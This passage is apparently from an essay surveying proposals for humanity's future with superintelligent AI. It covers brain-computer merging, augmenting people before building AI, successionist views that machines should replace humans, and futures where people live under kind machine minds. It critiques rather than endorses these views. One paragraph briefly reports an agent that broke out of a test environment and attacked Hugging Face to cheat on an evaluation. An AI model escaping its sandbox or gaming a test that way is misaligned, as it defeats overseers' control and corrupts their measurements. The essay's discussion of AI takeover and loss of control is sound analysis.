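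Musk expects AI to feel like a third layer of the mind if its link to the brain is fast enough. The first two layers are the limbic system, which produces drives such as hunger, and the cortex, which does most of the reasoning. People say "I'm hungry" rather than "my limbic system is hungry", and a person with the third layer would likewise say "I've got it" when the AI solved a problem. They would experience a disagreement with the AI as an argument with themselves. "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you," Musk told Urban. Urban understood this one night, but when he tried to explain it to a friend the next day, he left them both confused.

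The third layer also has a political purpose. Musk hoped that everyone who wanted the layer could have it, so that billions of people joined to AI would make decisions about the future together. One Superman with a tyrant's personality would be a disaster, but if everybody had the same powers, people could keep one another in check. Those who didn't merge would be useless, or something like a house cat, which Musk called "a good outcome".

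This argument is more complete than Sutskever's because it gives a reason why merging would make AI safer as well as making people more capable. That reason depends on communication being the bottleneck, which is doubtful. Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, pointed out in a 2023 comment on *We have to Upgrade* that an AI trying to help people would understand their speech very well. He thought the limit was the speed of human thought, so even a trillion-bit link would have only a person's thoughts to carry.

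Getting information into the brain is also harder than a figure in bits suggests. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book about the dangers of superintelligence. People can already take in text quickly by reading a screen. To improve on that, an implant would have to connect new knowledge to the person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists are still far from knowing how the brain represents those.

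A faster link to an AI with the wrong goals could make things worse. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, niplav argues that people have long experience of others trying to manipulate them through speech, but brains have never had to withstand an intelligent opponent acting directly on neurons. An interface that only read from the brain would avoid this danger, but it could not supply the third layer, which has to put the AI's thoughts into the person's mind.

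The comparison with the limbic system does not solve the problem. A person's cortex and limbic system develop and die together, so neither can do well for long at the other's expense. An AI running in a data centre could keep running after its user died, and could serve thousands of other people. It might feel like part of the person even though its goals came from somewhere else. Urban himself worried that a hacker might change how someone wanted to vote without the person noticing.

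Urban also asked whether an interface would be enough, given how much faster computers think. Musk agreed that it wouldn't solve every problem but called it "directionally correct" and asked why anyone would go in any other direction. That is a fair reason to fund the research, but a poor one to proceed with superintelligence in the belief that the interface will arrive in time. Musk did not claim that it would. He told Urban that he didn't want superintelligence to get too far ahead of a merged interface, and guessed that people without disabilities would be able to use one in eight to ten years. More than nine years later, according to 快科技's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), he admitted that devices were still very far from the bandwidth he wanted.

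### Altman's one team

Musk worries about the speed of communication, while Altman's argument in *The Merge* starts from competition. He argued that two species will come into conflict if both want something only one can have, and he thought humans and superhuman AI would both want to be the dominant species "on the planet and beyond". Altman therefore thought a merge was probably the best case, since everyone should want "one team" whose members care about each other's well-being.

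He didn't think people could avoid the choice by not building AI. He wrote that scientific advances eventually happen if the laws of physics allow them, so superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces would all arrive unless humanity destroyed itself first. People could either work out what a successful merge looked like or be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones directed what people did and social media determined how they felt.

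The conflict Altman describes is a real possibility, but merging is a strange remedy for it, because calling people and AI a team assumes the goodwill that the merge is supposed to produce. If the AI already cares about people, they can live alongside it without joining their minds to it. If it doesn't, it has little reason to accept them as teammates, and niplav points out that it would have a reason to remove them. A human partner who could change the AI's goals would be an obstacle to achieving those goals.

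Altman could answer that the AI's goals might form during the merge, with the human supplying them from the start. That would be a more interesting proposal, but he doesn't make it in the essay, and his examples of a merge in progress fit it poorly. In them, the machines mostly influence the people. He says that search engines decide what people think, and admits that he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms steered him toward.

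In May 2026 Altman said that OpenAI builds tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them". This is hard to reconcile with the essay. If OpenAI builds only tools, people have no rival to merge with, because a tool does not compete to be the dominant species. The two are easier to reconcile if the essay is a forecast and the later remark describes what the company intends. Altman also co-founded Merge Labs, which is developing brain interfaces, so he has not given up on connecting people more closely with machines.

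A company can intend to build a tool and still lose control of it. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models were still pursuing a task that people had set, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. By that standard they were still tools, whereas Altman's conflict between species would require AI that wanted things for itself.

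### Ball's argument against stopping

Altman asserts that nobody can stop AI, and the policy analyst Dean Ball explains what stopping it would take. In *Humanity's Next Leap*, an early 2024 essay in his newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, Ball predicted that everyone would soon command the equivalent of a ten-person company, then a hundred-person company, then a thousand-person one. The AI staff would work for their owner but deal with one another in ways people might not be able to follow in detail. Ball expected limits on how intelligent each AI became, but far fewer limits on their number.

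Ball argued that a hard cap on this growth would commit governments to using violence anywhere in the world to control the distribution of software, which anyone can copy for free. Otherwise they would have to destroy every AI data centre or place them all under a global authority. He thought any of these options would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion, and suspected that humanity would "roll the dice" instead. People would then need a new way to cope with the complexity, and he believed that closer fusion with machines was probably part of it.

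His version of fusion is much milder than Musk's. He compares it to writing, which required no surgery but changed how people think by letting them look at their own thoughts. He mostly discusses devices worn outside the head, such as earphones that might one day read brain activity, and accepts that a better user interface might be enough. He also suggests that fusion could help the AI. People know a great deal that they have never written down and may not be aware of knowing, and a system with access to brain data might be able to use that knowledge.

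Ball's warning about coercion is serious, but it is a stronger argument against a ban on existing software than against a halt to new superintelligent systems. Training the most powerful models takes large data centres and specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. A halt would still need intrusive inspections and some way of dealing with countries that refused. Whether that coercion is worse than the risk of building the systems depends on how likely they are to kill everyone, and Ball's essay doesn't include an estimate.

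He wants individuals to decide for themselves whether to merge, with strong protection for data about their minds and little early regulation. But he expects people who merge to outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so", and therefore doubts that markets alone would leave anyone a real way to opt out. He thinks the government would eventually have to protect those who did. This is a significant concession from someone so sceptical of government, because it means that unaugmented people would still depend on political protection even if others merged.

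### Making people wiser first

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea of augmenting people to keep pace with AI. They compare it to building a cyborg horse with 1908 technology to compete with Ford's Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car is possible in principle, but engineers would learn to build the car long before the horse, even with a twenty-year head start on the horse. An implant might let someone control ten computers at once, but a superintelligence could control a million, ten thousand times faster.

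They nevertheless think humanity should augment people, so that smarter humans can find a way out of the danger. That is a much lower bar than competing with a superintelligence. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, explains that they don't consider alignment fundamentally unsolvable, but think that at people's current level of intelligence, believing they have a solution is not strong evidence that they have one. Researchers who could reliably recognise their own mistakes would be valuable even if they worked no faster. Many researchers hope to hand the problem to AI instead, but then someone has to judge whether the AI's solution is right.

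A person whose intelligence had grown enormously might not stay trustworthy. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, part of a series of posts on augmentation that began on the forum Less Wrong in May 2026, gives two reasons to hope they would. An augmented person would start with human values, and could observe their own mind far better than engineers can observe an AI's. The proposal is to join an artificial network to the brain and repeatedly convert the network's activity back into biological signals, so that the person would experience some of the intermediate steps as well as the conclusion. The author admits they have no good answer yet for which algorithm would do this.

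The candidates would be people who have spent long careers helping others, are good at examining their own motives, and are well spoken of by friends and relatives. The author would augment a group of them, to reduce the risk of one person going in a strange direction. A reader suggested also looking for people who had kept costly promises when they expected no reward, because someone who was kind in general but had no commitment to existing humans might decide that those humans' atoms would do more good as something else.

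These precautions are sensible, but they can't settle whether augmentation is safe. Friends and relatives know how a candidate behaves with an ordinary amount of power, and the post says that typical people handle new power badly. It also describes a patient with an electrode deep in her brain who kept pressing a button that gave her pleasure and neglected her obligations. An augmented person would have many more ways to stimulate their own pleasure. And the more of the thinking the artificial network does, the less reassuring it is that the rest of the mind began as human. If it is safe to let a half-artificial mind grow because it started with good values, AI developers will ask why the same isn't true of an AI that started with good values. The best reply is that the human's values are better tested, but that is true only of the part of the mind that is still human.

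The plan also has a political drawback. Musk wants billions of people to have the third layer, but a few hundred augmented researchers might be enough to solve alignment. Everyone else would depend on their judgement and goodwill, much as Vinge's reviewer feared when he warned of a sinister elite. Under a lasting halt, governments could at least supervise these researchers. The post goes further and expresses the hope that they would carry out a "pivotal act", a decisive intervention that ends the danger from AI and gives humanity time to reflect. Few people would knowingly give a small unelected group that much power, even if its members did well in interviews.

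A simpler worry is that smarter people might build dangerous AI sooner. Niplav notes that most researchers now advancing AI are already very intelligent, and that those working on safety wouldn't necessarily get the implants first. Greater intelligence would help both groups unless it also made people wiser. This objection is much weaker if nobody is allowed to build superintelligence in the meantime, which is one reason the plan includes a halt.

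### Why only one of the plans needs a delay

More basically, augmented people can make better decisions about superintelligence only if they exist before someone builds it. A solution to alignment would be of little use to people who had already lost control of the AI, so Yudkowsky and Soares say augmentation is no substitute for halting AI research.

Supporters of merging to keep pace mostly assume that AI will advance whatever they do, and their plan is meant to work while it advances. Faster AI progress might even help by improving the interface between brains and computers. Timing matters to this plan too, as Musk's remark about not letting superintelligence get too far ahead shows. But he proposed speeding up Neuralink, whereas advocates of augmenting people first would slow down AI.

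*We have to Upgrade*, a Less Wrong post from March 2023, estimated that people would lose control of AI in about six years, around 2029, and that a substantial upgrade of the human mind was about fifteen years away, around 2038. If these guesses were right, upgrading people in time would require delaying the loss of control by at least nine years.

Several readers thought fifteen years was far too optimistic. One said that even a working method for making chimpanzees much smarter would need about fifteen years of adaptation, ethical review and testing before people could use it. Another had begun a neuroscience doctorate to enhance human intelligence, but left when AI seemed to be approaching faster. He had found that academic institutions put many obstacles in front of research meant to raise abilities above normal rather than cure disease. He wanted a delay of about twenty years, and thought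 extending it would be easier than shortening the research.

A long halt would also change which methods were worth trying. Musk chose implants over genetics because a child takes twenty years to grow up and "we just don't have that amount of time". Shulman agrees that genetic methods would take decades, but notes that large gains in adults are difficult because much of the variation in human ability comes from early brain development. The most effective methods may therefore be the ones that take a generation. Shulman is dismissive of the faster alternative, and estimates that existing methods of enhancement would let people keep up with advanced AI for only a few weeks or months.

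Evolution has left room to increase human intelligence. Natural selection would probably have found any simple change to the brain that made people much smarter at no cost, but *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* argues that engineers have resources evolution lacked, including metal, radio and almost unlimited electricity. People in rich countries can also easily eat enough to fuel a brain that burns more energy, which might once have starved its owner. These advantages don't establish how large the gains could be or how soon they could come.

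Advocates of augmenting people first therefore have a more coherent plan than those who hope to keep pace, but a much harder political task. They must win a halt before they have the wiser people who might be best at negotiating one. Brain interfaces might help a little before then. Shulman suggests that they could let American and Chinese leaders verify that each was telling the truth about an AI treaty. This wouldn't depend on making anyone more intelligent, though both leaders would have to let a device read their minds.

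### What would a merge consist of?

Niplav could find no public explanation of what merging with AI would mean, and found it worrying that Musk had founded a company on the idea. Most proposals described faster interaction. Someone at a keyboard can already correct, inspect or instruct an AI, and an implant would let them do so faster. If the implant doubled their speed and the AI then became twice as fast, they would be no faster relative to the AI than before.

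Popular usage doesn't clarify what "merging" means. In *The Merge*, a magazine profile of Neuralink's first patient, Vance writes as though AI were fused into the man's brain, but the implant he describes reads signals from the motor cortex so that the patient can move a cursor. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* reasonably objects that one of Altman's examples of merging, befriending a chatbot, doesn't sound like a true merge. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) even considers people merging with one another until fewer of them remain.

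Replying that all new technologies are vague at first isn't enough. Ball observes that the inventors of writing couldn't have predicted what it would do to human thought, but nobody had staked human survival on their getting it right. The feeling of unity can't define a merge either, since the machine might still be doing all the thinking.

A better answer would specify what passes between the person and the AI, and which of them does which part of the thinking. Urban reports a scale from the writer Ramez Naam for what the person receives. At one level, a person would know a fact the moment they wanted it, without noticing whether it came from memory or from a computer. At the highest level, they would deeply understand whatever they chose, as if they had read *Moby-Dick* and formed opinions about it. Sutskever's proposal needs this highest level, which Naam thought would take a very long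 time to reach, if anyone ever did.

On the sending side, niplav sketches several options. A person could rate possible futures through the interface, and the AI would look for ways to bring about the ones they rated highest. They could follow the AI's reasoning as it happened and reject bad steps. Or the human brain could do the long-term planning while the AI handled only short-term tasks. This last design is the most promising answer to the objection because it differs in kind from faster interaction. The AI would have no long-term plans of its own, and if the person withdrew, the combined system could no longer make any.

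A merge can have a definite meaning, but a design that depends on the human also has human limits. Long-term planning would proceed at the speed of a brain, and every idea from the AI would need translating into terms the person could grasp. The design would therefore face the same competition that pushes out unaugmented staff. Unless the human planner added something the AI couldn't supply, this sort of merging would survive only where rules held back AI that worked without people. Its supporters would then need a restraint on AI much like the one Yudkowsky and Soares are asking for.

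## The case for succession by machine minds

Musk, Altman and Yudkowsky all look for ways to keep people involved in deciding the future, but successionists think people should be willing to give up that role. They regard machine minds as humanity's heirs, and would consider it a success, or at least no great loss, if these minds took over and biological humans dwindled. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes them as believing that AI could become morally superior to people, which would make it wrong to hold it back or even to align it with human values.

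The case for succession overlaps with the case for merging. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many technologists reject machine heirs but still want posthumans to replace ordinary humans, provided the posthumans are transformed versions of the technologists themselves, perhaps as uploads. The most open advocates of succession care less about whether the successors were once human.

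### Moravec's mind children

Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* gave the view its best-known image, that of robots as humanity's grown children. Moravec expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, and far more intelligent ones to follow. People would benefit from the robots' work for a time. Then the robots would leave to seek their own fortunes, and humanity, like an aged parent, would "silently fade away". Moravec thought very little need be lost, because the robots could remember almost everything about the people who made them.

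Moravec's argument depends on the idea that humans have two inheritances, one genetic and one cultural. The cultural one consists of language, skills and knowledge, which people pass on by teaching, and it has grown far faster than the genetic one. It still needs human bodies, but it would stop needing them once machines could think, repair themselves and build more machines. Moravec compared this to a theory of the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who proposed that life began with self-copying crystals of clay. Organic molecules first served the crystals and later came to reproduce without them. Moravec thought culture would leave genes behind in the same way.

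Most parents accept that their children will outlive them, and many are glad of it. Machine successors can be compared to children, but children share their parents' needs, and having a child does not displace the neighbours. The comparison works best if culture is the inheritance that matters and machines receive it. Today's language models arguably do, since they learned from an enormous quantity of human writing. But in *The future of AI*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton expects AI to learn from its own experience, which he thinks will be much more powerful than learning from human data. Machines that had worked out the world for themselves might inherit very little from human culture, which would make it harder to call them humanity's children.

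### De Garis's two camps

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who worked on artificial brains in Japan and China, expected humans to fight over whether to build their successors. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that engineers would learn to build "artilects", godlike artificial intellects trillions of times more capable than a human. People he called Cosmists would want to build them out of something close to religious awe, and would consider the fate of one species on one planet a small matter beside minds on that scale. Those he called Terrans would want to stop the Cosmists, because nobody could be sure how an artilect would treat humans.

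De Garis reasoned that the Terrans would have to attack before the artilects existed, because they would lose afterwards. He thought a war fought with late twenty-first-century weapons would kill billions. He expected some people to try to become artilects themselves, but thought the biological part of such a hybrid would be negligible, so the Terrans would see them as machines too. He sympathized mainly with the Cosmists, although he said he feared for his grandchildren.

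De Garis's war is a guess, and it would require two organised, well-armed sides. He does at least take seriously how many people would object. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, describes a similar possibility but advocates only debate and persuasion.

### Sutton's four steps

Sutton's case for succession is much calmer. He works at the University of Alberta and won the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error. In *Richard Sutton*, he gave Patel an argument in four steps. First, no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they won't stop at human-level intelligence. Fourth, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power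 over time. Sutton concludes that succession "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans" is inevitable.

A world run by Yudkowsky's augmented researchers would satisfy that conclusion, so it is not an argument for machine successors in particular. It also gives no date, only words such as "eventually" and "over time". These make the steps easier to accept, but an outcome that is certain in the long run might still be a century or more away. A treaty that held for that long would matter a great deal to everyone alive now. States have kept some agreements without a world government, including the ban on biological weapons that Bill Joy took as his model.

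The last step of Sutton's argument is the weakest. Humans did gain power over less intelligent species, but the most intelligent humans rarely run countries, and a very intelligent AI might keep working for someone else. Sutton would need to show either that it couldn't, or that its owners would gradually lose control anyway, as Kulveit and colleagues argue.

Sutton's timetable was slow. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* gives his earlier estimates for something like human-level AI as a 25% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. In Singapore he said that superintelligent agents would take several decades, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*. By contrast, many people in San Francisco thought by November 2026 that self-improving AI was only months away.

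Sutton also wants people to feel better about succession. He divides the history of the universe into four stages, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life now gives rise to designed things. In his account, plants, animals and people are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Designed minds will understand how minds work and can therefore change them much faster. Sutton says people can choose to be proud of these minds as their offspring or to be horrified by them.

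By this standard current AI hardly belongs to the age of design. Engineers choose the training method and the data, but they cannot explain most of what goes on inside the finished model. They can still copy it perfectly, so it seems a lot like one of Sutton's replicators. A later stage also doesn't have to be a better one. Patel argued that if the next generation of humans were going to be Nazis, their being human would not make it safe to hand over power to them. Sutton replied that most people already have little influence over the world, and that its present state is "pretty bad". Patel answered that a Russian who was fed up with the tsar in 1900 would still have wanted to know what kind of change was being proposed.

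### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who founded the research firm Emerj and hosts an interview series on what should follow humanity, has tried to define a "worthy successor". TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes his definition, under which the successor would exceed all of humanity in capability, intelligence, "ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value". In his own essays and talks, Faggella says it must have consciousness and autopoiesis, or self-creation, meaning that it would keep developing new powers and forms instead of settling into one. He thinks what deserves to continue is "potentia", roughly the whole range of powers by which living things persist, from shells and claws to mathematics. Shapiro (2026), who once held similar views, takes "potentia" to mean something like the spark of life. His *AI is not your tool or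 slave. It is your successor* says Faggella gives humans a duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

The argument depends mostly on the word "subsequently", which makes moral value follow from ability and toughness. But a tyrant is not a better person for being brilliant and hard to kill. Anyone who applied the same scale to humans would have to rank clever, healthy people above everyone else, which is the habit Ferrando finds at the root of Western humanism. Faggella can avoid this by basing moral value on consciousness, but he would then have to explain why a more capable conscious being matters more than a less capable one.

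Faggella also interviews people who disagree with him. In *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed a different kind of successor to hope for, a wiser civilisation that includes AI. This would not require humans to disappear.

### Musk and the bootloader

On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk posted that propagating superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". He had been using the image for twelve years. Arena's *The Silicon Man* quotes an August 2014 post in which he hoped people were not just a bootloader for digital superintelligence, but said this was, unfortunately, "increasingly probable". He said much the same in April 2025, but without hoping it was wrong or calling it unfortunate.

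The AI critic Gary Marcus thought Musk meant he was ready to replace humans with machines, and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller said the mask was off. Torres reports that Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, read Musk's words as a claim that people were building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) more cautiously said that Musk had recast his old warning but remained concerned about safety.

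A bootloader normally stays on the disk after it hands over control, so the post's image, taken literally, implies that humans lose control but leaves open whether they survive. Musk's other statements that year fit this reading. In July he told *The Economist* that humans would not be in charge of the world in ten years (Novak, 2026, *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*). On 20 October he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that human control over a vastly superior intelligence was not workable as engineering. In Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese version of the conversation, he compares future humans to chimpanzees in a nature reserve, whom the AI would observe from a distance.

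Musk went further in humanity's favour in an interview that *Tablet* released on 1 December. According to Huxiu's translation, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he said that people should not leave the stage even if machine intelligence came to exceed theirs millions of times over. He argued that humans should remain as a safeguard because nobody yet knows how robust digital minds are. His preferred future is the Culture of Iain Banks's novels, where superintelligent machines look after humans and help them flourish.

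Marcus was therefore right that Musk accepts a world run by machines, but probably wrong that he wants people gone. The December interview came after two months of criticism, so it is weaker evidence of what he meant in October than an earlier statement would have been. A backstop that has no control over the system it backs up would be of little use until that system had failed.

### Will it happen, would it be good, and should anyone hurry?

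Successionists often move between three claims that each need their own argument: that succession will happen, that it would be good, and that people should hasten it.

A person can expect succession without wanting it. An employee of a large AI lab told Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, that superintelligence could no longer be stopped and that he could see no outcome other than permanent rule by an AI, with luck a kind one. He called this "not my preferred outcome", but better than everyone dying, which was his main fear.

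People who believe succession is inevitable still have a reason to prepare, because some successors would be much better than others. Sutton told Patel that there could be good and bad outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with his remark in Singapore that superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good". But he thinks it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, and would rather people concentrated on their own lives and families. That would leave the choice of successor to the people building AI, who are not showing the same restraint.

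The possibility of a good successor is also no reason to hurry. An unworthy successor would be a disaster by successionists' own standards, and they would get only one attempt. Bostrom weighed delay against risk in a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*. Every year of delay in settling space wastes the energy of countless stars that could have supported happy lives. But those stars will burn for billions of years, so he calculated that cutting the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A successionist who accepts this calculation should be in no hurry. Faggella seems to see the problem. In January 2026 he and the journalist Robert Wright (2026) discussed succession scenarios to avoid, and compared successionism with accelerationism, the view that technology should advance as fast as possible.

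Building a worthy successor would also be difficult. *A case against successionism for galaxy brain gavin* argues that even getting an AI to want to preserve the right traits would be a hard alignment problem. One of its examples is the right degree of stability between generations. Each human generation has to differ enough from the last for people to adapt, but not so much that they soon lose their good qualities. A machine civilisation would need a similar balance, and its designers might not think of this until too late. Successionists therefore can't skip alignment. If they solved it well enough to trust an AI with the whole future, they could presumably make one willing to share that future with humans, so they would still need a reason to replace humans.

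*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a psychological explanation for the view's appeal. Thinking about the risks of AI is painful, especially for someone who works on it, and calling humanity's replacement inevitable, desirable or heroic relieves the pain. This may explain why people so easily combine the three claims. It doesn't show that any of them is false, since the belief that humans will always matter is comforting too.

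### Consent and consciousness

The most obvious objection is that nobody asked the people who would be replaced. Torres says approximately 8.3 billion people, nearly the whole world population, do not want digital minds to take over. That figure is rhetorical and doesn't come from a poll, but successionists are plainly a tiny minority. Sutton accepts that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", but people cannot adopt superintelligence one at a time, and a single company could impose it on everybody.

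Successionists can reply that no generation agrees to the next one, and that most people have never had a say in who controls nuclear weapons. The second point is true, but it does not justify imposing another such decision on people. The first is stronger, because a parent does not need humanity's permission to have a child, even one who will grow up to change the world. But laws and other people limit what that child can do in ways that they would not limit a superintelligence. A truly voluntary succession would have to wait until every community had accepted it or died out naturally, which could take many centuries and might never happen.

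The objection that should worry successionists most is that the successors might not be conscious. If they felt nothing, they might fill the galaxy with brilliant science and machinery that no one could enjoy. Functionalists such as Max More would say that any machine that worked like a human brain had a mind. But an AI can be more capable than people without working like a brain, and no accepted test would show whether it was conscious. One commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* thinks it illegitimate to rule out every form of succession now, but agrees that people should think very carefully before making irreversible changes. That seems right, and it is an argument for waiting, because people could still choose succession later but couldn't reverse it once they were extinct.

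### Page, Musk and the charge of speciesism

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, gave the most famous reply to all this. Musk used to stay at Page's house once or twice a month, and they often talked about AI. In the December interview, Musk said they fell out at his own birthday party in the Napa Valley. He told Page they had to make sure that humans still existed in the future, not only machine consciousness. Page called him a speciesist, and Musk asked which team Page was on. Musk says he founded OpenAI because the man in charge of most of the world's AI talent did not seem to care whether humanity survived.

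That is Musk's account, which he has repeated for years. The Israeli newspaper Maariv also reported it in *חשבתי שאני יהודי*. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue, presents Page's side more sympathetically in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. According to Tegmark, Page thought that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Tegmark also recalls the accusation of speciesism.

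The philosopher Peter Singer popularised that word for giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. The charge is serious when applied to AI, because if a machine could suffer, being made of silicon would be no excuse for tormenting it. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes Sutton making a similar point when asked whether he would be at peace with AI wiping out humanity: "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." The question comes from a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price. In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore credits Price with the phrase "cheerful apocalyptics".

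A person can agree with Sutton about DNA and still object to replacement. Equal concern for machines would protect them from cruelty, but it would not entitle them to anyone else's home. A talented family has no right to evict a less talented one, and the less talented family can refuse to leave without thinking itself superior. To oppose replacement, Musk only has to claim that humans may defend their own survival.

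Some philosophers defend a stronger loyalty to humanity. In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams imagined benevolent aliens who understood humans well and concluded that the universe would be better without humanity. He thought a human who sided with the aliens would have misunderstood what ethics is for, and he asked that person much the same question Musk asked Page. Critics can reply that racists also appeal to loyalty to their own kind. That reply succeeds against anyone who would use loyalty to justify harming others, but it is much weaker against someone who only declines to build a rival, because a mind that nobody has created has no interests to harm.

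Once conscious AIs existed, that defence would no longer cover everything. Sutton asks whether parents would want a button that turned their child off for doing the wrong thing. They wouldn't, but they do restrain small children, and courts lock up adults who are dangerous to others. People could likewise limit what a conscious AI could do without claiming that its life was worth less than theirs. It would be much harder to justify creating millions of such minds and deleting them when convenient, so anyone who wants to keep humans in charge has a reason to avoid making conscious AI.

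## The case for a good life without being needed

Someone can accept rule by AI without wanting people to merge with machines or die out. Unaugmented people would not have to keep up with AI or be useful to it, as long as the minds in charge were kind or bound by lasting rules. Machines would do the work, and people would live as they pleased. The idea is older than electronic computers, and its versions differ over who would make the decisions, what people could do and whether they could leave.

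### Bernal's human zoo

The physicist J. D. Bernal described an early version in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929). He thought humanity was close to satisfying everyone's basic needs, and asked what people would do after that. He expected scientists and technicians, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, to rebuild their bodies as machines and move into space, while everyone else stayed on Earth much as before. He gave this future, or something like it, about an even chance.

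The scientists would hold power without formally taking it. Bernal expected their committees to remain advisory, but thought that progress in psychology would make advice more powerful than force. Everyone else would enjoy their bodies, the arts and their religions, and would gladly let the more efficient scientists run the machinery that provided for them. The scientists would keep them in "perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom". Earth might become "a human zoo", so well managed that the inhabitants wouldn't realise they were there for observation and experiment. They could hardly ask to leave, and if they ever noticed that something terrifying had happened, it would be too late to act.

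Bernal knew that earlier elites had never split the species. Aristocrats differed only superficially from other people and did not keep moving further ahead, so either they fell or their advantages spread to everyone. He thought mechanical bodies would be a real barrier between those who had them and everyone else. Scientists still needed the rest of humanity's labour and talent and felt loyal to it, but he expected both ties to weaken. AI could remove the need for human labour and talent altogether, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, and an AI would be loyal to people only if its makers had managed to make it so.

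The zoo was also the gentler of two outcomes Bernal described. He wrote that one world might not have room for both altered and unaltered humans, in which case the altered would reduce the numbers of the unaltered until they were no longer a serious inconvenience. Space offered a way to avoid this, since the altered humans would want to live away from Earth.

### Kurzweil's unmerged humans

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) calls people who keep their biological brains "mostly original substrate humans". The substrate is the material a mind runs on. Kurzweil expected minds running on computers to become much smarter than humans and eventually to hold political power. In a passage that Mind Matters (2021) reprinted, his critic William Dembski complained that people who refused to upload themselves would become "pets", a word he attributed to Kurzweil.

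These people could presumably stop being pets, but only by accepting the augmentation they had refused. If they stayed as they were, their safety would depend on gratitude. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark quotes Kurzweil's speculation that AIs will respect humans "for giving rise to the machines", but replies that nobody should assume AIs will feel gratitude. Humans do feel it, but not enough towards the DNA that made them to give up birth control.

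### The Culture

The Culture, a civilisation in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels, is probably the most attractive picture of people living under machines, and it is the future Musk says he prefers. In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks wrote that its thirty trillion people live mostly in enormous artificial habitats that AIs called Minds look after. Machines too simple to be conscious do the drudgery, so the Culture exploits nobody. It has no laws. A person who behaves badly stops getting invited to parties, and a murderer is offered treatment and gets a drone that follows them for life to make sure they never kill again.

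Formally, people govern themselves. Anyone can call a vote on anything, and everyone affected, human or machine, has one vote. But machines usually carry out the decisions, and Banks describes the levers of power as widely distributed and "very short". Humans have even less influence aboard a starship, because the Mind is to the ship as a brain is to a body. Banks writes that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" to the humans aboard, whose status is "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

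People can leave the Culture for another civilisation. They lose its technology when they go, and Contact, the branch that handles foreign relations, makes sure they don't arrive with too great an advantage over the locals. Whole habitats have left too. Before a major war they voted on whether to fight, and the minority declared itself neutral. Many of its members never rejoined.

Banks argued that living in space makes this freedom possible. A government can surround a rebellious town on a planet, but a self-sufficient habitat is hard to control, and destroying it also destroys its value. This argument is little comfort to people on an Earth that AI already runs, where there might be no other civilisation to move to.

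Banks's critics mostly accept that the Minds are kind, but complain that they leave humans with little to do. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* notes that a habitat's Mind monitors every inhabitant to ensure contentment. Fetlińska, in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks’s Culture Series*, quotes the critic David Pattie's remark that the Minds in the novel *Excession* play out the main plot over the humans' heads. *Amputation of Destiny* compares the Minds to Aslan, the divine lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Without him, the children could have led the armies themselves. Laws to stop Minds from manipulating people wouldn't answer this complaint, because a perfectly honest Aslan would still leave the children with little to do.

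Banks wrote that people hate to feel exploited, but "they also hate to feel useless". He thought the Culture's citizens would find mere enjoyment slightly empty, and that Contact's good works among poorer civilisations let them feel "vicariously useful". This solution requires other people to have problems, and most citizens can only take pride in work that others do.

Nearly all the people of the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's novels, are augmented. They have inherited genetic changes that make them significantly more intelligent, let them switch off pain and release drugs into their own blood, and help them live for 350 to 400 years. Some prefer to stay closer to the original human form, and Banks doesn't suggest that they suffer for it. But the Culture is fictional, and the novels are better evidence of what readers would like than of how superintelligent machines would behave.

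### Protectors and zookeepers

Tegmark describes twelve possible futures. In several of them people live alongside a superintelligence that they do not control, including these four:

| Future | Who decides | What unaugmented people may do | Whether they can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
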